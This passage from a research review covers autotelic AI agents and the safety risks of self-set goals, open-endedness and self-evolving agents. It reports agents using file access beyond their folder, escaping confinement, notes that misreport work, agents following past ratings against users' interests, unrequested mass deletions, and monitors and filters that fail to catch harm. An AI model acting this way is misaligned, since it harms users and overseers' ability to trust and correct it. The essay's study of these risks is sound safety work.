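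The operator also supplied some of the ideas. One Opus agent treated its exchange with the operator as a game and asked about its "win condition". The operator replied that it was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal". The agent then took up the idea that limits create meaning.

Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy here, while Opus 4.7 built towers on the island. The two versions had different prompts, and the island also offered more to do. Some Eko agents also wrote about their situation in the early trials, when they could find signs of an experiment.

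Szeider notes that none of his agents asked for more abilities or tried to continue after the session ended. This is only mildly reassuring, because there was little more they could have gained. When early Eko agents had access to files outside their own folder, some used that access.

Nachkov and colleagues asked for goals much more directly. They instructed their agent to generate a task at a fixed point in every run, and told it in the system prompt to be curious. The agent looked through the files around it only when encouraged to explore, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. It could answer questions about the agent described in those files, but it didn't connect that agent with itself. Its model has only 4 billion parameters, so the contrast with Eko may come from the model rather than the way the researchers asked. Still, explicitly telling the agent to invent a task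 clearly wasn't enough to produce variety.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes a longer and messier trial, in which six agents ran among people on the chat service Discord. The share of the agents' messages that were unprompted grew until such messages dominated. During the trial, however, the researchers changed several things, including how they presented the agents' situation to them, and they say they can't cleanly separate the effect of that change from the agents' own development. They also counted a message as unprompted if nobody had written in the previous fifteen minutes, so a slow reply could count.

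### Whose goals they were

Nobody asked Eko for a stone heart or a game of basketball. No separate program proposed tasks, as one does in Voyager, and no reward made one activity better than another. Thirteen agents with the same instructions did different things, so the particular goals can't simply have been in the instructions. Eko also meets the usual definition of an autotelic agent.

Sceptics can attribute some of Eko's activity to the automatic message. Eko could rest but could not end the session, and each time it stopped, the program sent a message urging it to go on. Agents in the early trials fell idle after a few hours, which suggests that this pressure helped keep Eko active. The goals are also familiar. Basketball, stone circles, constellations and memorials are common subjects in human writing, and the calculators and leap-year checkers of Nachkov and colleagues' agent are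 common programming exercises. Szeider likewise thinks that training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did.

The thirteen agents' histories could differ even if the agents all had the same character. A model picks its words partly at random, and what it writes in its notes affects what it does over the next hour. Agent 12's focus on ground patterns, for example, may be due in large part to one wrong sentence about jumping in its notes.

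The familiarity of the agents' goals is a weaker objection than it seems, because hardly any human goal would count as someone's own if it had to be free of other people's ideas. A child who plays football didn't invent the game. The automatic message is a more serious problem, because an agent that gets another message whenever it stops will produce some kind of activity, and this can't show that the agent would have continued without being asked. A simple experiment would give each agent a command that permanently ends its run, and count how many use it and when.

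Cloos told Czech Television that agents can already set their own goals if people let them (ČT24, *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*). He added that this doesn't mean they always do so of their own will, and that the same agents can follow instructions exactly.

Eko chose its particular goals, in the sense that no person or other program chose them for it. The study gives little evidence that it has a lasting drive to set goals, but for a designer who wants to know what an agent will do, the choice of goals is the more pressing issue. The researchers wrote Eko's description and the guidance for its memory files, but could not have predicted from either that it would cancel a juggling record. They write that this kind of self-direction can conflict with oversight, so they want agents to play only in safe, closed-off worlds.

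### Play and experience

Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed by the study. But according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, she told *MIT Technology Review* that the models may be playing, but the paper doesn't show that they are. She wanted more evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour.

Cloos and colleagues say that they describe behaviour and don't identify what produces it. But Cloos argued to ČT24 that because the agents' play made them better at new tasks, it shares some of the causes of human and animal play and doesn't merely resemble it. This doesn't answer Yiu, because an apprentice who does only what he is told also gets better at new tasks. Without a comparison group that practised assigned tasks, the improvement doesn't show that the agents were playing rather than gaining experience in some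 other way.

Research on children suggests a more direct test. Cloos and colleagues cite a finding that preschoolers explore a toy more when the evidence about how it works fits more than one explanation. A researcher could put two new objects on the island, show Eko clearly how one works, and leave the other ambiguous. If Eko spent longer on the ambiguous one, that would be some evidence of curiosity about causes. If it treated both alike, the headings in its notebook might explain its experiments better than curiosity does.

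The paper leaves open whether Eko enjoys anything. Digital Trends' *What does an AI agent do when it's left alone* also says that the research doesn't establish enjoyment or curiosity. ČT24 went further, writing that one agent, after losing objects in the ocean, behaved as if it felt the emotion that people associate with loss. The agent did build a memorial and walk around it, but a model that has learned from human writing could reproduce what people do after a loss whether or not it felt anything.

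Asking the models doesn't settle the question either, as Szeider found. After the tenth cycle of each run, he had each of the six models continue from the agent's history and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). A model was therefore often reading another model's words as its own past. The ratings agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.23. After reading GPT-5's histories, GPT-5 gave an average rating of 1.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 7.3. Grok 4's rating depended heavily on what it had just read, with 1.0 after its own histories and 9.3 after Sonnet's.

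## Arguments that self-set goals weaken designer control

Eko's designers couldn't predict what it would do, which did no harm on a simulated island. In other settings, a designer who doesn't know what an agent will pursue may find out too late to steer or stop it. Researchers mostly discuss this problem in terms of open-ended systems, which include anything that keeps producing new results. Biological evolution is one example, and an agent that never ran out of new goals would be another.

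### Setting incentives instead of goals

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. The designer of an ordinary learning program decides what it should achieve and rewards it for that, while the designer of an open-ended system sets up conditions that might lead to something good. A regulator similarly makes rules for an economy without deciding what each company produces.

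A designer can lose control in two ways. The incentives written into the system may not match what the designer wants, and the agents it produces may develop desires that don't match those incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate both with biological evolution. They imagine that its purpose was to produce good and intelligent beings, though it rewards only survival and reproduction. Humans developed desires such as hunger and lust, which helped their ancestors survive and have children, but people now overeat and use birth control.

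The paper doesn't treat every mismatch as a failure. If people cared only about reproducing, they would place little value on justice or creative work. Similarly, an AI system that stopped pursuing a badly chosen incentive might do better than one that pursued it ruthlessly. But people approve of having departed from evolution's incentives partly because they have the desires that resulted. A designer, like evolution, would have set the original incentive but might not share the system's new desires, and so would have no guarantee of liking the outcome.

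The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, the toads caused great ecological damage without solving it. The breeders could keep choosing which animals reproduced, while nobody could do that with the toads after their release. This suggests that control depends on being able to keep intervening, though a few examples can't establish it. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations.

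One analogy compares two societies that are trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help someone build a weapon. In the other, a central agency restricts what scientists study and share, which makes dangerous discoveries less likely to spread but slows progress. The designer of an agent that sets its own goals faces a similar choice, because tighter limits on those goals leave the agent fewer unexpected discoveries to build on.

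### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) favour open-ended systems. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, they argue that an AI system couldn't outperform people across a wide range of tasks without being open-ended. In their definition, an observer watches a system's outputs, which could be inventions, programs or an agent's goals. After seeing the first $t$ outputs, the observer predicts a later output, $T$. The prediction's error is $\ell(t,T)$, and its average over chance is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

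Novelty means that the outputs become harder to predict for an observer who stops learning:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, whenever the observer stops learning, every future output is followed at some point by another that this observer would predict less well.

Learnability means that a longer history improves prediction:

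$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

For any future output, an observer who has seen more of the history predicts it better.

The noisy television fails the novelty condition because the observer eventually learns all there is to know about random static. If someone keeps switching it to random, unrelated channels, it may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them.

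The novelty condition applies to an observer who has stopped learning, but a designer can keep watching. The table uses invented numbers for three systems that each produce one output a week and meet both conditions.

| Observer | Error in week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops learning after week 1, any system | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Keeps learning, system A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
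| Keeps learning, system B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps learning, system C | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The prediction errors are $(T-t)/t$ for system A, $T-t$ for B and $T-(t+1)/2$ for C. As an observer keeps learning, its predictions a fixed number of steps ahead get better for A, stay equally accurate for B and get worse for C. The definition therefore leaves open whether an attentive designer can keep up.

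People may fall behind because they forget. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles who forgets what a derivative is and then can't follow an article on the chain rule. They point out that once a system's outputs become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for them. The definition of open-endedness therefore excludes the most worrying case, a system that people can't follow at all.

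Few existing systems meet the definition of open-endedness for long. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, produced fewer surprises after about a month of training. A frozen language model by itself isn't open-ended for an observer who can model its training data, though it might become part of an open-ended system.

Hughes and colleagues are enthusiastic about open-ended systems but list several dangers. Such a system could invent things that people use to do harm, or could do harm itself if it acts in the world. People might not understand its results well enough to oversee it, or might understand them and still be unable to guide it. Society might adapt too slowly, and parts that are safe separately might be dangerous together. They consider solving these problems a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

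### From novelty to danger

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use nearly the same definition to argue that safety work must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. According to their paper, designers have some basis for predicting what a system trained on a fixed reward will do, because it will tend to do things that earn a high reward, but they lack that basis with an open-ended system. For example, if an open-ended system makes scientific discoveries, one of them might help someone create a dangerous biological agent, and nobody can tell at the start which discoveries it will make.

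A fixed reward helps a designer predict an agent's behavior only if the designer has thought of the ways to earn it. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. Agents with assigned goals can therefore already be hard to predict, and self-set goals add to that problem.

Being hard to predict is also different from being harmful. An agent that writes ever stranger poems could meet both conditions of the definition without hurting anyone. A program that deletes the same folder every night does damage even though it is easy to predict. Sheth and colleagues accept a version of this point. They write that an alignment failure, in which a system's behaviour no longer fits human values, is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also requires a measure of human values.

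Their account of safety adds a measure of harm, $h$, in the same way. If $M_t$ is what the observer has learned by time $t$, the estimated risk of a future output $A$ is

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

A safety check made at time $t$ fails if an output at time $t'$ has an acceptable risk, at most $\epsilon$, but a later output at time $t^*$ does not:

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

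Both risks here are estimates made at time $t$, so this observer can already see that the later output may be dangerous, and could stop the system in time. It would be worse if the observer learned of the danger only when the output arrived:

$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_{t^*}(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

The definition of open-endedness does not imply that either failure will happen, but it is still true that a safety check made today may not cover the goals an agent sets later. Suppose an inspector examines 300 of an agent's goals, picked at random, and finds none harmful. If the agent's future goals come from the same distribution, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them are harmful. If the agent has since learned new skills and proposes goals that build on them, the calculation no longer applies. LMA3's language model, for example, proposed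 no goals during the first 4,000 episodes, so an inspection in that period would have provided no information about its proposals.

This problem can arise in any system whose goals change after the check, even if the system isn't open-ended forever. Agents with assigned tasks have a related problem, because users keep thinking of new requests. But a user knows what they are requesting, whereas an agent that sets its own goals may start on one before anyone has seen it.

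Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety tests have to continue for as long as the system keeps changing. They also say that such systems face an unavoidable trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. That is too strong as a general rule, because a badly designed system could improve on all three at once, for instance by replacing a slow, unreliable safety check with a fast, accurate one. The trade-off is more plausible for a well-designed system, where any further checking takes time.

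Sheth and colleagues also discuss the view that open-ended methods can improve safety, for example by generating varied attacks on other models to reveal weaknesses before anyone exploits them. They agree that this is useful, but reply that a method can find failures in other systems and still introduce new failures itself.

A designer can lose control over which goals an agent chooses, how it pursues them, and what it learns along the way. Most proposed safeguards help with one of these more than the others.

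### Which goals the agent chooses

Goals written in ordinary language are much easier for designers to check than goals stored as lists of numbers inside a network. A person can read "tidy the kitchen" and approve it before the agent starts, and another program can filter goals automatically.

A filter is more likely to let a harmful goal through if the generator keeps proposing new wordings of it. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. This can happen even if the generator isn't trying to evade the filter. OMNI-EPIC's task generator, for example, keeps proposing tasks until its interestingness model accepts one.

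A filter that checks one goal at a time can also miss harmful combinations. "Put the plug in the sink", "turn on the tap" and "leave the kitchen" are harmless separately, but together they cause a flood.

People can teach an agent which goals to have, as well as block some goals. Sigaud and colleagues describe an example, IMAGINE, the agent that recombines the words of known goals. A simulated partner watches the agent and describes some of what it does, such as "you grasped a red rose". The agent then treats grasping red roses as a possible goal. The partner never gives orders, but it influences the agent's goals by choosing what to describe.

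Teodorescu and colleagues tested how a partner's descriptions of an agent's achievements affect the goals it learns in a simulated science kitchen. When the partner named only achievements from the researchers' list, the agent scored an average of 72 on the listed goals. When the partner named everything the agent had achieved, the agent discovered around 50,000 goals but scored 0 on the listed ones. The researchers stopped those runs halfway, but the agent had shown no sign of learning the listed goals by then. This is strong evidence that feedback can steer a small agent that learns from scratch. A language model starts with many more possible goals from its training, so a few descriptions may influence it less.

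Sigaud and colleagues also describe GANGSTR, an agent that stacks blocks. Its tutor suggests a goal at the limit of what the agent can do, and then one just beyond it. The agent learned best when it received a moderate number of suggestions and chose its other goals itself, so some outside control made this agent more capable. But GANGSTR always pursues a suggested goal at once, so the experiments can't show whether an agent would give up a goal it preferred. Sigaud and colleagues say that a more realistic agent would have to weigh such suggestions against its own goals, and that some agents would then be less teachable than others, as is true of children.

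Another reply is that language models will propose familiar goals anyway. Hughes and colleagues share OMNI's assumption that these models have learned human ideas of what is interesting, and Eko's basketball and stone circles fit this. But people also write about fraud and revenge, so familiar goals can be harmful. If the prompt always requires a goal unlike all earlier ones, the generator will also eventually run out of familiar goals.

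### How the agent pursues a goal

Even an approved goal leaves many decisions to the agent. Sigaud and colleagues describe another block-moving agent, DECSTR, which can receive an instruction such as "put the red block close to the blue block". There are many ways to do this, and with practice the agent learned to pick one that took few moves. Choosing the easiest method is convenient with blocks, but an agent asked to keep a library quiet might lock the doors, which would stop people from using the library.

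The wording of an agent's goals may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. Teodorescu and colleagues gave one agent 14 ordinary goals and 100 impossible ones, each consisting of "a substance called" and a made-up word. The agent still scored 68 on the ordinary goals, not significantly worse than the 72 above, apparently because the impossible goals led it to try varied things from which it could learn. Most of its goals were nonsense, so someone reading the list would have learned little about what it did. This agent couldn't interpret English, so the problem should be smaller for a language model, which can. Some of the problem remains, because a language model can also misreport what it has done. Before Eko corrected its juggling record, its notes described fifty cycles of juggling that had not happened.

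To catch such mismatches, someone has to compare what the agent wrote with what it did. Cloos and colleagues could do this because Eko reasons in English and their software recorded every state of the island. But the thirteen runs produced 390 hours of recordings, and they used a language model to label them. Sheth and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which cheap monitors check everything and pass suspicious cases to people or more capable models. This saves human effort, but neither people nor the more capable models see the cases that the cheap monitors miss.

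Cloos and colleagues confine play to closed-off worlds because they think an agent, like a child, should explore freely where that is safe and follow instructions strictly where it isn't. They write that an agent should not improvise when driving a car on the road. On the island, a bad idea wastes only simulated blocks. Confinement deals well with the danger of the experiments themselves, provided that the agent can't get out, as some could in the early trials.

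Agents that act in the real world can't always find out whether an action is dangerous by trying it, because the attempt may do the damage. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple test of whether a search can avoid this, in which a novelty-seeking robot must discover as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Sheth and colleagues suggest letting agents explore only actions close to ones already known to be safe. A tighter limit should reduce crashes, but it also makes it harder to reach very different behaviours that could lead to further discoveries.

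A behaviour that is safe in a simulation may also be unsafe outside it, because no simulation is exact. A robot that learned to climb on simulated boxes could crush a real one. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks to come from this mismatch. They suggest training agents in one simulation and testing them in a more realistic one before building the robot.

### What the agent learns

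A playground can limit what an agent does while it is there, but it doesn't stop the agent from using what it learned after it leaves. Cloos and colleagues compare play to a childhood that comes before the work an agent is eventually asked to do, so the agent is supposed to keep what it learned.

A designer can read and edit Eko's notes, but the notes grew at a roughly steady rate over the thirty hours, and the agents rarely deleted anything, so the designer has more to check every hour. The designer also needs to know which notes are wrong. Agent 12's mistaken note about jumping was marked as verified, and someone who didn't know the island might have believed it too. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could correct such errors by sharing what they have learned, since different agents made different mistakes. That should help if the agents check each other's claims, but sharing would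 spread the errors if they only copy them.

True beliefs can also weaken a designer's control. Suppose Eko's designers had wanted to keep blocks off the Spire and had relied on its height, since even the fastest throw from the ground falls short. Once an agent learned to throw mid-jump, a technique that did surprise the designers, the barrier would have failed even if they had read and approved every goal. Designers can remove a dangerous technique from an agent's notes only after they recognise it, and the agent may discover it again.

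Predicting what an agent will learn is difficult partly because small differences early on can have large effects later. Sheth and colleagues add that this makes results hard to reproduce and hard to trace to a cause. Researchers could measure how serious the problem is for agents like Eko. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running an open-ended system for a fixed time, then making several copies that continue separately, to see how far they diverge. Cloos and colleagues' software can already save and resume both agents and worlds. If ten copies of an agent saved at hour 10 had learned mostly the same things by hour 30, a designer could run one copy ahead of the others in a closed-off world and use it to predict them. If the copies had learned very different things, the designer could learn little about the others by checking one.

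## Safety tests of agents that change through their own experience

Researchers have begun to measure whether agents become less safe as they learn. Most of these tests involve self-evolving agents, which change their own memory, tools, prompts or weights but work on tasks that people assign. The results therefore can't show which goals an agent would choose. They are still relevant to autotelic agents, because many also keep notes, reuse skills or train on their own attempts.

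### Training on self-written exercises

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that causes unintended harm. In one experiment with self-set tasks, they tested four Absolute Zero models, which had learned by writing and solving their own programming problems, and compared them with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. The table shows how often each model responded safely to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and how often the two coding models refused 160 requests for malicious programs.

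| Starting model | HarmBench, before | After | Malicious code, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% | 59.5% | – | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% | 57.0% | – | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% | 63.5% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 5.0% |

All four models also did worse on two other sets of harmful requests. Shao and colleagues note that safety fell even when the exercises contained nothing openly harmful, so a person who read and approved every exercise would not have prevented the decline.

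The comparison can't show whether writing the exercises made the models less safe or whether any further training would have had the same effect. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safety. Separating the two explanations would require training the same starting models on human-written problems as well. The two base models also hadn't received the training that usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the results may not carry over to models with stronger safeguards.

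SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, generates harder practice tasks as it improves. After practicing, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of tests, up from 39.5%. On phishing websites, which try to trick visitors into giving away information, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. On captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, the rate fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. In one test, a user wanted to frighten people on social media by inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video. The original agent refused, but the trained one started editing the video.

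### How a successful shortcut spreads

An agent can also become less safe by remembering something that worked. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent granted an unreasonable refund request, and the customer gave it a high rating. The agent stored the action and its rating. When later customers contacted it, it retrieved this memory and offered refunds even to people who hadn't asked for one. This pleased the customers but cost the business money.

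The researchers ran the simulation for 100 rounds and tested the agent with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, it had granted the unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60. This single history is an example of how such a change can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would.

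The stored record was accurate, unlike the false beliefs in some Eko agents' notes, because the refund had earned a high rating. A designer who checked the memory only for factual mistakes would have found nothing wrong. The agent erred by treating the rating as the purpose of its work and offering refunds to customers with different problems.

Shao and colleagues tested other models on 40 cases they wrote in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with memories of past actions and their ratings. In one medical case, the agent offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to a patient who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the past ratings against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. No model did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories, these figures measure how easily a bad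 precedent can mislead a model, not how often agents would collect such precedents in ordinary use. Prompting agents to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

A stored program can cause similar trouble. Another experiment tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an ordinary compressed archive, then reuse it on an archive with file paths designed to reach protected system files. On average, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without making the necessary checks. But an agent that wrote new code for the second task might leave out the same checks, so the 65.5% can't all be attributed to reuse.

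### Harmless practice, harmful requests

An agent can become less safe even when its stored experience contains no bad shortcut. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in seven models whose weights did not change. The agents collected lessons from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks, with up to three relevant lessons added to each prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that four of the models carried out before and after collecting lessons.

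| Model | Browser tasks | Other web tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |

The other three models, all smaller versions of Qwen3, also became less safe on every set of tasks. Some of the increases are only about two percentage points, but 21 increases out of 21 would be hard to explain by luck.

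A longer prompt could make a model less careful regardless of its content. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, in a version of the experiment where agents kept adding lessons as they worked. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks at the start, 51% with the lessons and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the lessons mattered more than their length.

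In cases where the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, many lessons described how to complete a task but not when to refuse. Others described actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a home.

In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the changes, depending on the model, had a less worrying explanation. The lessons mainly taught the agent to format its commands correctly, so it could complete tasks it had previously failed. Those earlier failures had made it seem safe. This makes a fall in measured safety harder to interpret, though the harm would be just as real once the agent could act.

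Zhao and colleagues then let agents store experience from 50 harmful tasks as well. The agents became less safe when they stored records of carrying out these tasks, and records of refusing them limited the decline in safety. But agents with records of refusals completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

### Comparing an agent with a copy that doesn't change

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) tests whether an agent's own changes cause its later failures. The researchers built a simulated workspace for a personal assistant, with 89 files covering a fictional user's emails, calendar, health, finances and other records. One agent could change either its instructions, its memory or its tools in response to feedback, while a paired copy running on the same model could make no changes. The researchers tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

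Each sequence began with five tasks that encouraged useful changes. For example, an agent preparing for a medical appointment might learn to combine details from emails, insurance records and a calendar. The researchers then stopped the agent from changing and gave it five safety tests. If an employer asked about the user's availability, the agent might reveal medical details because its new procedure was to combine everything relevant.

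The agents that had changed failed 316 of 720 safety tests. Their unchanged copies failed none because the researchers kept only tests that those copies passed. The researchers then revised them to find versions that the changed agents would fail, so the results for every version they tried are more informative than these totals.

| Tests counted | Changed agents failed | Unchanged copies failed |
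|---|---|---|
| Final tests | 316 of 720 (43.9%) | 0 of 720 |
| All versions tried | 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) | 833 of 3,435 (24.3%) |

The difference in the second row is about eight percentage points. In 514 versions only the changed agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged copy did, so the changes sometimes coincided with safer behaviour. These figures may exaggerate the danger, because the search was for cases in which the changes had made an agent less safe. The changes did make the agents more capable. On the final tests, the changed agents completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies.

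Das and colleagues point out that this comparison links failures to the whole process of change, not to a particular note or tool. To link a failure to one item, they would need to compare two agents that differ only in that item. Cloos and colleagues did this by deleting single pieces of knowledge from Eko's files, but they measured skill rather than safety.

Changes to tools led to more failures than changes to instructions or memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private information only if asked, when it should have done so by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that looked for warning signs in the agents' written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harm that came through tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the program it runs.

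The workspace follows the design of personal-assistant software such as OpenClaw, which keeps an agent's instructions and memory in files. One user's report that such an agent rewrote its instructions and then did harm would show that this can happen, but not what the agent would have done with its original instructions. The unchanged copy is useful because it helps answer that question.

### Why a failure can outlast its repair

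Finding an unsafe change helps only if the system then stops using it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this problem with small programs that decide whether an action is allowed. Language models repeatedly revised the programs, often to make them run more efficiently.

One program originally checked for permission before every action. To avoid repeated checks, a revised version stored the answer and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. The revised version passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let permission depend on a grant held elsewhere. Withdrawing that grant didn't change the token's version number, so the revised version kept acting without permission, while the original still worked because it checked every time.

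GPT-5.6 Sol made the revisions in 24 of the 72 histories in this experiment, and in 22 of those the new rule made its current program unsafe. Programs revised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail instead by not doing work they were allowed to do, and those revised by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

All the systems then received the new rule along with updated tests. Zhang and colleagues varied which programs had to pass these tests: the one the language model would revise next, the one that would run, both, or neither.

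| Programs that must pass the updated tests | Unsafe after further revision |
|---|---|
| Neither | 22 of 72 |
| Only the one to revise | 22 of 72 |
| Only the one to run | 0 of 72 |
| Both | 0 of 72 |

When a system relied on old scores to decide what to run, it kept selecting unsafe programs because they had scored well under the old rule. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in 22 of 48 histories that used parts of two existing systems for improving programs. In all 22, the system had stored a correct program but didn't select it. After the scores were updated, none of the selected programs were unsafe on the original tests, but 3 of the 48 were still unsafe on new combinations of events, which shows that the method depends on how much the tests cover.

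A failure can also persist because some systems keep the current program even when it and all proposed revisions fail the tests. A safer rule is to return to an earlier program that passes the current tests, or to stop until a program passes them.

Returning to an earlier correct version can also help with repair. In one comparison, language models revised 42 failed programs, starting from either the failed version or the correct original. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models started from the failed version, compared with one when they started from the original. The benefit varied greatly between models. In a longer experiment, systems that tested every program from the start, or returned to a valid earlier one, ended with correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing.

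These remedies depend on people writing correct rules and tests. An autotelic agent may invent a goal that no safety test covers, so the system might have no reliable way to decide which earlier version to restore.

Later versions of an agent may also inherit bad changes. In a survey, Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which misleading practice tasks led a self-improving system to add an instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further practice on clean tasks. According to the survey, there is still little evidence about how well such systems can be repaired across successive versions.

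### Harm without invented goals

*CONTRA* (2026), a study of personal assistants that users can configure, reports that agents sometimes interpreted incomplete instructions in extreme ways and deleted large numbers of files or messages without asking what the user meant. These agents chose a harmful way to pursue an assigned goal, which is a different loss of control from inventing a goal of their own.

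The same study found that harmful actions were more likely when a "heartbeat", an automatic signal, started the agent than when a user was talking to it. In heartbeat mode, the agents tended not to contact the user for confirmation. This mode is closer to how an autotelic agent would work, because no new request from a person starts the run. But the agent may still be following standing instructions, so the result could be due to the user's absence rather than any choice of goals. Szeider suggests that tendencies seen in agents without a task may also appear in ordinary use when an agent is idle, has an ambiguous task or is recovering from an error.

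### The missing safety comparison

None of these experiments compares how safe the same agent is, while it learns, when it is assigned goals and when it sets its own. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) come closest in *Read and Ignore*. They put ten language models in four simulated public services, including a city deciding how to spend part of its budget. Some prompts, such as "Do what you want," let the agent choose what to do. Another told it to write a short summary of the files.

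With the open-ended prompts, agents wrote something or set themselves a task in 18.7% of runs, compared with 86.0% when they had to write the summary. In about 80% of the open-ended runs, they wrote no files and continued until they ran out of turns or time. Attempts to test the limits of the environment made up 0.7% of all turns, and most of these were only reasoning about blocked software. The study used fairly small or older models that did not change through experience, so it can't show how self-set goals would affect safety over time.

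An agent that does nothing will seem very safe in any such comparison. When Kozachek and Srivastava told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a real problem in 87% of runs, far more often than the other models. It was also the only model whose files contradicted the records, which happened in 35% of its runs. Researchers would therefore have to measure harm relative to how much an agent does, as well as per run.

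A better experiment would include the comparison groups that the Voyager and Eko studies lacked. One group of agents would set its own goals, a second would receive goals from people, and a third would be assigned the first group's goals. After equal practice in isolated environments, all three would take the same safety tests. If the first and third groups were equally safe but the second was safer, the danger would come from the goals themselves. If the third group was safer than the first, choosing their own goals would also have made the agents less safe.

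The researchers would also have to keep other kinds of human involvement equal. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) considers it an open question whether an agent can stay safe when people have no influence on its goals, feedback, updates or actions. An experiment that removed all four at once couldn't show which one had kept the agent safe.

It would also have to be large. If the true failure rates of the two groups were 24% and 32%, as in the full set of SEABench tests, each group would need about 500 independent tests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tests of the same agent are not independent, because one bad note can affect all of them, so the researchers would need many agents with separate histories.
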